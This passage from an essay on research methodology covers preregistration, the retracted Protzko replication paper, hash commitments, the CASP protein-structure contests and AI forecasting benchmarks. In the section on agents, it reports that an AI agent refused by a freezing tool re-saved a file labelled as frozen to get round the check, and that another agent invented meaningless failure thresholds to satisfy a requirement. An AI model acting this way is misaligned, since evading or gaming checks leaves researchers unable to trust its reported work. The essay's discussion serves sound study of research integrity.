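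A mismatch of this kind contributed to the retraction of a paper by prominent advocates of preregistration. In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings and then tried to replicate them. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and credited large samples, preregistration and similar practices. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper, announced in *the reforms are working* that effects in independent replications were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's own test. For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims, or 55%, were successfully replicated.

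The paper stated that all its analyses had been preregistered. Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that the project originally set out to test a "decline effect", in which merely studying a phenomenon makes it weaker. The data did not support this hypothesis, and most of that result appeared in the supplement. The paper focused instead on replicability, using measures that were not in the plan. The choice of measure mattered because the 86% included laboratories' replications of their own findings.

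The computer scientist Jessica Hullman searched the project's online files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis of replicability (Hullman, 2023, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*). In March 2024, the magazine Spiegeloog found a registered plan for analysing the replications, but none for the paper's causal claims. The authors had preregistered part of the work, but not the part that supported the title.

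The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months in which Hullman served as a reviewer. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the grounds, which include "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim" and selecting outcomes with knowledge of the data. Even a complete preregistration would not have justified the causal claim, because the study had no control group of laboratories working without these practices.

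The retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings are false. Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog on which Hullman wrote, commented that a great many published papers have similar faults and that this one had faced a higher standard. Peer reviewers had accepted the claim of complete preregistration, but critics could demonstrate the mismatch because the project's original plans were public.

### Sealing a prediction without revealing it

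If a researcher publishes a plan in advance, a competitor might take the idea, or people who read the prediction might behave differently because of it. With a cryptographic commitment, the researcher can instead fix the prediction now and reveal it later.

The tool is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Suppose the prediction m consists of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The researcher generates a long random string r, joins it to m, and publishes only the hash:

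c = H(r, m).

Once the results are known, the researcher reveals r and m. Anyone can then compute the hash and check that it equals c. If the researcher had changed even one answer, the hash would not match c.

The random string r keeps the prediction secret. Ten yes-or-no questions have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. If c were computed without r, a reader could hash all 1,024 and see which one matches c.

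The small number of possible answers also makes it possible to cheat. Someone who knows nothing can seal all 1,024 sets of answers in separate commitments, wait for the results, and open only the correct one. That commitment is genuine and correctly dated, and nothing in it shows that the other 1,023 exist. Someone who seals k different random guesses has a k in 1,024 chance that one of them gets all ten questions right, which passes 5% at 52 commitments.

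An author could seal many predictions and reveal only one that came true. To fix this, a registry should list every sealed prediction under its author's name and count each unopened one as a failure. Readers then know how many predictions the author made and can give a success less weight if there were many. The registry must also prevent one person from using many accounts, for instance by checking identities. Ordinary preregistration has the same problem wherever authors can keep their entries private, because they could file several rival plans and publish only the one that worked.

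Even a perfect registry proves only that a prediction existed by a certain date, not that its author didn't yet know the result.

### When an experiment takes minutes

The results of a large clinical trial may take years to arrive, so a plan filed at the start almost certainly came before them. But an AI agent can run an experiment in minutes, look at the outcome, and then file a "preregistration" that predicts it, so a genuine filing date doesn't show that the prediction came first.

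Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try. She is replying to John Horton and colleagues, who argue that the benefit of preregistration is hard to see when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She also considers whether publishing the code is enough. Published code lets others rerun the final experiment, but it doesn't reveal the prompts and models that the researcher tried and dropped.

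Her proposed template is for behavioural experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, but most of it would also suit research that agents carry out. The researcher records the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for retrying or excluding responses. If another model will grade the answers, the plan must also include that model's version and instructions. A study may adapt as it goes if the plan states the rule for each change in advance. For example, researchers could commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and to using harder questions if it exceeds 90%. They can also register a set of prompts and models, with the method for combining the results, to avoid depending on one arbitrary setup.

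The template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests before registration, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. They must also attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about both, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. This deterrent is weaker when agents do the work, because an agent has no career to lose and the person who signs the form may not know what the agent tried.

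For an agent, the record is binding only if the outcome does not exist yet, and so cannot be looked up, or if someone outside the agent's control logs its access to the data. For example, a custodian could release a dataset only after receiving the plan, and the log would show that the agent first opened the file afterwards. Logging is harder when the agent generates its own data, for example by questioning a language model, because the log must then cover every call to that model, including calls from other accounts. It may be simpler for someone else to repeat the registered experiment on new questions.

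In *Research-Native by Construction*, the IdeaHorizon Team (2026) describes its platform, which prevents an agent from starting an experiment until the agent has frozen a preregistration. Before anything runs, the software compares the experiment's settings with the frozen plan, item by item. It also keeps the project's files in a hash-chained ledger, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow.

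The team cites an earlier test as its reason for enforcing the rule in software. The freezing tool refused an agent's request to freeze a document, so the agent saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen and described this workaround in its own record. An instruction in the prompt would not have stopped the agent, and a check afterwards would have come too late.

So far the only evidence for the platform is the team's own account, which reports no benchmark and illustrates the system with two completed projects. In one, agents working unattended refuted the hypothesis they had preregistered, which is at least the kind of result the design should allow. An operator who holds the only copy of a hash chain can still discard the project and build a new chain from the beginning, or run twenty projects and show one. Publishing each project's first plan in an outside registry would mostly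 solve this problem, for the same reason that a registry of commitments must list every envelope.

### Does preregistration help if the theory is weak?

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that preregistration doesn't solve a more basic problem. A statistical test is informative about a theory only to the extent that the tested hypothesis follows from that theory. Suppose a psychologist holds that stress impairs judgement and registers a prediction that noise will slow people down on a puzzle. If it does, many other theories would have predicted the same result. If it doesn't, the psychologist can say the noise was too mild to cause stress. Fixing the analysis in advance doesn't strengthen the link between the noise and the theory. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to think that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

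One of the IdeaHorizon Team's checks required every hypothesis to have a numerical threshold for failure. An agent working on a historical topic with nothing to measure invented thresholds under which a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 would refute it. The resulting plan was precise and dated, but meaningless. The platform now requires a source for each threshold, and without one, the criterion must be qualitative.

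Defenders of preregistration mostly concede the point and say they never offered preregistration as a cure for bad theory. In his comment on the retraction, Gelman argues that it makes it harder to get impressive results out of bad research, and so gives people less reason to do such research. That is plausible, but none of the studies above measured it. Daniël Lakens, one of Scheel's co-authors, argues instead that a plan made in advance lets readers judge how easily the test could have proved the prediction wrong. The decline effect supports his view. Registering the idea did not make it less far-fetched, but it failed a test that the plan had specified.

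*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) rejects, as a general principle, the rule that researchers must not use the same data both to find a hypothesis and to test it. It also rejects the idea that exploratory research implies poor statistics. A reply on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, *the torture of straw men*, objects that the paper attacks cruder claims than reformers had made. Devezer and colleagues are right that reusing data can be legitimate, because an analyst who knows exactly how the data influenced the choice of test can sometimes correct for it. But the correction requires a complete account of the search, which a reader doesn't have when an agent has fitted a hundred models and reported one. A plan fixed in advance makes that account unnecessary.

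Szollosi's objection is serious for explanations, but it hardly applies to claims about predictive accuracy, because these can be tested without relying on a theory to link the claim to the test.

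## Blind assessment against unpublished results: how CASP works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests claims about predictive accuracy against unpublished results from laboratories. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked research groups to predict the shapes of molecules, mostly proteins, that experimenters have measured or are about to measure.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, known as residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of residues cheaply, but measuring the shape can take years, so a program that computes the shape from the sequence saves a lot of work. Before CASP, developers usually tested such programs on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers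 who do this risk biasing their predictions towards the known results.

### One round, from the laboratory to the meeting

The seventeenth round, CASP17, took place in 2026. Under the rules and timetable in CASP (2026), laboratories could offer targets (molecules to predict) until 10 July. A laboratory either sent the sequence to the organisers or ticked a box when depositing the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. The PDB then withheld the entry for eight weeks. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* asked laboratories to publish nothing about the structure until predictions had closed, including in preprints, conference abstracts or pictures on a web page. Laboratories had to hand over the coordinates, which give the position of each atom, by 1 September. The organisers may therefore not have had the answers for some targets while the predictors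 were working, and in those cases could not have leaked them.

The organisers released the sequences a few at a time from late April. CASP's *Questions and Answers* set two deadlines. Servers, which are programs that return models without human intervention, usually have 72 hours. Expert groups, whose members may also use their own judgement, usually have two weeks. A team entering both ways must register twice under different names. Keeping the entries separate shows how much human experts add to the software. Experts did better than servers for much of CASP's history, but in 2024 the best entrant on individual proteins was a server.

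Each group may submit up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. For complexes, in which several chains bind together, the organisers at first withhold the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain the complex contains). They then re-release the target with this information, and three days later they add a large set of ready-made models from the MassiveFold team. Comparing a group's scores between stages shows how much it depended on each kind of help. For the round, CASP reports 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers, and nearly 26,000 submissions.

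The deadline for predictions was 11 September. A centre at the University of California, Davis, handles all the submissions and calculated scores, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*. Independent specialists then assess each category. They may not compete in the category they judge, and competitors may not contact them about it. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the assessors compare the models with the measured structures without knowing which group made which model.

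The assessors have some analytic flexibility, because they may add new measures they consider appropriate. Blinding stops them from choosing a measure to suit a favoured group. Where possible, they also apply the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see what difference a new measure makes.

The organisers scheduled the results to appear online the day before the meeting opened in Rome on 30 November. They invite talks from the groups with the most accurate models and the most interesting methods. A group that has not submitted an abstract describing its method cannot give a talk or be recognised by the assessors, but the abstract does not affect the accuracy scores. The assessments later appear in a special issue of a journal, which in recent rounds has been *Proteins*.

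### How a model gets its score

The best-known measure of a single protein chain is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". The scoring program lays the model over the measured structure and counts the share of residues that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) It repeats the count for 2, 4 and 8 Å, each time looking for the overlay that fits the most residues, and averages the four percentages:

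GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

If a model places 40% of its residues within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å, it scores (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4, or 68.75. A perfect model scores 100.

The root-mean-square distance between the predicted and measured positions is a more familiar measure, but a few badly placed residues can dominate it. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 90 residues within 0.5 Å and misplaces a loose tail of ten residues by 20 Å. Its root-mean-square error is about 6.3 Å. A second model that misplaces every residue by 6.3 Å has the same error, although it places no residue accurately. The first model has a GDT_TS of 90 and the second has 25.

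Another weakness of GDT_TS is that it gives every residue the same weight. In a protein of 400 residues, a pocket where a drug binds might involve 12. A model that misplaced all 12 by more than 8 Å would lose only 3 points, but it would be useless for designing the drug.

Complexes need another measure, since a model can get each chain right but join the chains in the wrong place. One option is the F1 score for contacts between chains, which penalises both missing and incorrect contacts. If the measured complex has 50 contacts and the model has 60, of which 40 are correct, the score is 2 × 40 / (50 + 60), or 0.73.

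Allowing five models also affects the ranking. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that two teams, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, led the 2024 round on complexes when assessors counted each group's best model, but by less when they counted only the model each group ranked first. The best-of-five ranking tests whether a method can produce a good model, whereas the first-choice ranking also tests whether it can pick that model out. Someone who needs a structure and has no measurement to check it against needs a method that can do both.

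CASP also tests how well groups can estimate the accuracy of models. In 2024, groups had to pick the best of about 8,000 models of each target. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of that round, compared the chosen model with the best one available for 24 single proteins on which the models differed appreciably. Models chosen by the confidence scores that the program AlphaFold2 attached to its own models typically scored about 0.02 below the best, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Those chosen by the best independent methods scored about 0.05 below.

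### What the contests have settled

Progress was slow for many years. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that developed AlphaFold, has charted the best team's median GDT_TS on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. Between 2006 and 2016, that median was about 40 or lower. AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 raised it to 87 in 2020.

Other measures show the same two jumps. In 2018, according to DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, AlphaFold modelled 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments to high accuracy, compared with 14 for the next-best method. In its call for targets for 2026, CASP describes 2018 as the first year in which groups computed the folds of most proteins correctly. For 2020, DeepMind reported a median error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold2, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method, measured along the main chain and leaving out the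 worst-fitting 5% of residues.

Competitors accepted these results before they could examine the programs in detail. After the 2018 contest, the Harvard researcher Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote of a "broad sense of existential angst" among protein-folding researchers, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. AlphaFold2 won in 2020, but *Nature* did not publish its full method until 2021. Rivals had good reason to look for a flaw. They could have blamed a favourable choice of test proteins if DeepMind had tested the program itself, but DeepMind had neither chosen the proteins nor seen the answers.

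The next jump came in 2022, in predicting complexes, after groups adapted AlphaFold to them. CAPRI, a related contest that assesses complexes jointly with CASP, counted high-quality models for about 40% of that year's targets, up from 8% two years earlier.

In 2024, progress stalled in several areas, but for different reasons. For single proteins, the median GDT_TS of the best model from any group had already passed 90 in 2020. It rose a little in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold3 had come out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most models now agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. They point out that poor models are becoming rarer while the best ones are no longer improving. However, 21 of the 54 proteins and protein segments that they scored still had no model above 90, and 18 of these came from targets of at least 500 residues. Models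 of large proteins may therefore still have room for improvement.

The median contact score for complexes was about 0.8, probably below the limit set by experimental error. Even the leading groups modelled only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Complexes of an antibody with the molecule it recognises were especially hard, probably because the two did not evolve together, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch.

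The 2024 results for RNA were much worse. On 42 RNA targets, the best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones, and almost every model was poor when no related structure was available as a template. CASP's organisers write that other researchers had claimed deep learning had solved the problem of computing RNA and DNA structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the main reason for the poor results is a lack of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Researchers who tested a program on published RNA structures could easily have missed the failure, because many of those structures would have had relatives in the program's training data.

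The first reported placings from CASP17 come from an article by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). According to the article, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, stoichiometry, complexes overall and immune complexes, which include those of antibodies. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks among their models. The information comes from the supercomputer centre itself and includes ranks but no accuracy scores. A team can come first on immune complexes while getting most of them wrong, so the ranks do not show whether the plateau has ended.

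### Why the design works

CASP depends on a steady supply of unpublished structures. Laboratories determine these structures for their own reasons, so the contest does not have to pay for the measurements. In 2024, 56 groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets, and the first sixteen rounds used about 1,300. Laboratories that supply targets may co-author papers in the special issue, and the assessment sometimes helps them improve their structures. In 2024, an assessor compared the models with the experimental data and suggested corrections to three of the measured structures.

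Because each answer becomes public soon after the contest, nobody can use it again as a blind test. Competitors may train on it and study their mistakes, but the next round has different targets, which makes it hard to overfit a method to the test.

CASP also checks predictions against measured structures that none of the competitors controls, and most subjects have no comparable check. Comparing a prediction with the measured structure shows directly where the program put an atom in the wrong place. Without that comparison, a reviewer who doubts a new program has to argue about its assumptions.

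Competitors also broadly agree on how to measure the distance between a model and the experimental structure, and most of the usual measures existed before the models did. Such agreement is easier to reach for shapes than for most scientific claims, but it is still incomplete. For small drug-like molecules bound to proteins, the field usually counts an error of up to 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept an error that large, and suggest a threshold of 1 Å. AlphaFold3's median error on the 2024 targets was just over 1 Å, so it failed on about half of them by the stricter standard.

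As in the Fragile Families Challenge, having many groups attempt the same targets helps to distinguish a hard problem from a weak method. For almost every drug-like molecule in the 2024 round, at least one group submitted an accurate model, so those targets were evidently solvable, even though most individual methods failed on many of them. But the best score from any group overstates what a user could achieve, because the user would have to know beforehand which group to trust.

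### Where it strains

A hundred targets are enough to detect an improvement as large as AlphaFold's, but they are much less informative about small differences, especially within categories. The 2024 round included eight immune complexes. The group kozakovvajda did impressively on them by combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method, but scored poorly on three. If we count the other five as successes and treat the eight as a random sample, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also could not tell how much of the success was due to the older method, because the score applies to the whole procedure. Separating the effects of its parts would require further experiments.

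The targets depend on what laboratories happen to be studying and are willing to withhold, so they are not a random sample of proteins. The organisers also now ask for difficult cases. Their rule of thumb for 2026 is that if AlphaFold3 can model a structure well, it is probably not worth submitting. This helps show where methods fail, but the scores will understate how well AlphaFold3 works on ordinary proteins.

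Favoring targets that AlphaFold3 gets wrong may also bias comparisons between programs. Suppose AlphaFold3 and a rival each succeed on 70% of proteins, and their failures are unrelated. On the proteins where AlphaFold3 fails, the rival will still succeed 70% of the time and look far superior, although the two are equally good overall. The actual bias should be smaller, because most competitors build on AlphaFold and share many of its failures, and because AlphaFold3 won't fail on every target.

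Changes in the targets also complicate comparisons between years. The median contact score for complexes rose slightly from 2022 to 2024, but the assessors suspected that part of the gain came from an easier set of targets. Running an old program on the new targets helps to show how much of a gain comes from better methods and how much from easier targets. CASP did this in 2024 with a server based on AlphaFold2, and AlphaFold3 was only modestly better.

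Secrecy occasionally fails. In 2006, the PDB released the structure of one target, T0295, a day before predictions were due to close. According to Baker Lab's *Latest news from CASP7*, a copy of the organisers' notice, the organisers closed the target at once and cancelled every model they had accepted after 12 June. They could limit the damage because they knew when the structure became public and when each model had arrived.

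A related structure that is already public is harder to deal with, because a program may have learned the answer from it without anyone breaking the embargo. Using related structures is legitimate, and biologists want programs to do it, but a good score is then weak evidence of how the program would do on molecules without such relatives. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk about a blind contest for RNA structures, Zhichao Miao (2026) calls data leakage "a real AI-era risk". He proposes separate categories for targets that a program could have learned from its data and targets unlike anything it has seen.

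Experimental error limits what CASP can measure. If a model and a measured structure differ by less than the uncertainty of the measurement, the difference does not show which is closer to the truth. One way to find this limit is to measure the same thing twice. In 2024, CASP asked groups to predict the arrangement of water and ions around an RNA molecule, and the assessors had two independent experimental studies of it. The agreement between the two studies showed the best score a prediction could reasonably achieve. All the predictions scored well below it. Faults in the simulations were one possible reason, but radiation damage to the sample, for example, could also have affected the comparison.

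Some categories still have no satisfactory measure. Many proteins move between several shapes, and an experiment may capture only some of them, so a predicted shape that does not appear in the experimental results may be wrong or may be real. For one flexible link between two parts of a protein, the assessors therefore compared the predictions with two kinds of indirect measurement. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other. Keeping the results secret does not help the assessors decide which measurement should count for more.

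### Other blind challenges

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) tests structure-prediction servers every week. The PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming structures a few days before the structures themselves, and CAMEO sends those sequences to the servers and scores the replies automatically. Developers get many more targets than CASP offers, and they don't have to wait two years to learn whether a change helped. But CAMEO has no expert assessors who might notice a kind of failure that the standard measures miss, and its targets are limited to whatever the PDB releases that week.

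The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R), which no longer runs contests, asked competitors to predict how small molecules bind to proteins. Each entry had to name the software and its settings and state whether anyone had inspected or adjusted the results by hand. These disclosures depend on the competitor's honesty, but they help readers interpret a good score, which may be partly due to a chemist's corrections.

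The DREAM challenges apply blind assessment to many biomedical questions, often with data that organisers cannot hand out. In the Digital Mammography challenge, which began in 2016, competitors wrote software to detect breast cancer in X-ray images. They were not allowed to download the images, so they submitted their software and the organisers ran it. The organisers checked the results against whether each woman was diagnosed with cancer within a year of the scan. No single program beat the radiologists, but combining the best programs with a radiologist's judgement gave fewer false alarms for the same number of cancers found.

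CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) asks teams to propose molecules that will bind to a given protein, then buys and tests them. Most of the answers do not exist when the teams submit their lists, so nobody can leak them. In the first challenge, 23 teams proposed 1,955 molecules for a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, and 73 appeared to bind in the first test. The teams then chose similar molecules for a second round, and CACHE confirmed binding with two different kinds of test for only seven families of molecules. The first test alone would have made the methods look much more successful. But each molecule costs money to test, and CACHE tests only molecules that a team proposed, so it can identify bad suggestions but not how many good molecules every team missed.

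## Predicting results that do not exist yet

Nobody can leak the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, whereas a laboratory may already hold the structures that CASP competitors have to predict, and someone could leak those. No model can have memorised a future outcome in training, no agent can find it with a search engine, and nobody needs to trust a custodian to keep it secret. The forecaster only has to leave a dated record of the prediction before the event, such as a registry entry or a published hash.

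This protection ends when the first person learns the outcome, which may be well before the public does. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Nobody could know the total until the quarter ended. After that, some Tesla employees probably knew it, and it could have leaked before the company published it.

### Scoring a probability

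Forecasters usually state a probability, because few events are certain. The most common way to score it is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score for a set of questions is the average.

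*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a live test of AI forecasters, uses the Brier score because it is strictly proper. This means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If the event has a true chance q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If an event has an 80% chance, the honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has 0.20. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% does not favor the honest forecast in this way, because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

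The term q(1 − q) is large for coin tosses and tiny for rare events, which also makes Brier scores hard to compare between sets of questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, gets about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. A Brier score is therefore useful mainly when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

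### How many questions it takes

Suppose ten unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. An expert forecasts 80% for each and a rival forecasts 60%. The expert's expected Brier score is better by (0.6 − 0.8)², or 0.04, per question. On each question, the expert gains 0.12 on the rival if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. The rival therefore wins if six or fewer events happen, which has a 12% chance, and ties if exactly seven happen, which has a 20% chance, so the better forecaster is not ahead after ten questions about a third of the time.

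A test needs about 125 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold. If the rival forecasts 75% instead of 60%, the test needs about 2,000. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a live contest for AI agents, calls the statistical power of its 50-round evaluation marginal.

These figures apply to independent questions, but one event can settle many questions at once. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 predicting American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. Someone who assumed one winner would do badly if wrong but very well if right, and would have a better chance of topping the rankings. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over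 several periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the result.

### Live contests between people and AI

ForecastBench scores forecasts of events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates its "dataset" questions from records on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices. Language models are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, who clearly beat the best model in 2024.

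The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions alone, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, a first for AI. The test for a difference in overall accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data provide no good evidence that either side is better. Establishing parity would require an equivalence test.

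The human forecasts also date from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from earlier in 2026, explains that the original superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute also accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

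Market questions have another weakness, because a system can score well by copying the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median didn't meet this demanding standard either, but a system that only matches the price may have contributed nothing of its own.

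Metaculus compares people and AI more directly, by giving them the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters had three days for each of 99 questions. AI systems, or bots, answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their results on 198 other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot its place. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score was

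100 × ln(b / h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60% and the humans 66%, the bots scored −9.5.

The bots' average was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of about six points either way, so the summer estimate is less precise than the spring one and adds little evidence of further progress towards equality.

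AI had a more striking success in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in a field that large, the winner usually needs luck as well as skill. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had compared such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with an AI forecasting company. The live contests are strong evidence that AI forecasters improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, and that the best are now close to the best people on questions that resolve within months, but they don't settle which are ahead.

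### Why tests on past events mislead

Developers who don't want to wait can backtest a forecaster, which means testing it on past events using only information from before a chosen date. Backtesting is fast, but it loses the main advantage of forecasting because the answers already exist and can leak in several ways.

First, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone had asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that it is now 2025 and that the question has been resolved can infer that the answer is no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way. The problem is worse for questions written from later news reports, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether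 someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. The dataset also included altered versions with the opposite answer, but even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions.

Search engines also leak information about later events. Websites update old pages without changing the date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, an association that dates from the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

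Finally, the outcome may have been in the model's training data. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's knowledge, but only as a guide for users. GPT-4o, with an official cut-off of October 2023, answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.

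Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that leaks inflated any published result. Some flaws may help all systems equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by using an archive of old news and a model released before the events. Backtests are still useful for choosing between versions of a forecaster, like a validation set, but a claim to match human experts needs a live test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) bases that claim on questions whose outcomes were already available, so it is weaker evidence than the contests at Metaculus.

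### Forecasting experiments

Most tests of whether AI can predict research findings have used experiments that were already complete. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects, and asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so memorised results cannot explain the accuracy. However, these results already existed, so this was a test with withheld answers rather than a forecast. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions exactly twice as large as the true effects would still have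 a correlation of 1.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) changed the findings in published abstracts, left the background and methods alone, and asked language models and human experts which version was real. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the experts. This is weak evidence that models can predict experiments, because a model might recognise the original or notice that the altered text reads oddly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy because even a small fine-tuned model exceeds 80%.

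Wen and colleagues tested a harder task, predicting which of two machine-learning ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs. With a tool for searching earlier papers, the fine-tuned model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52%. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a model that changed its answer got no credit for that pair.

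Twenty-five researchers judged 45 of the pairs, five to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have been right on 27. The 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, so its lead over the experts is uncertain. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

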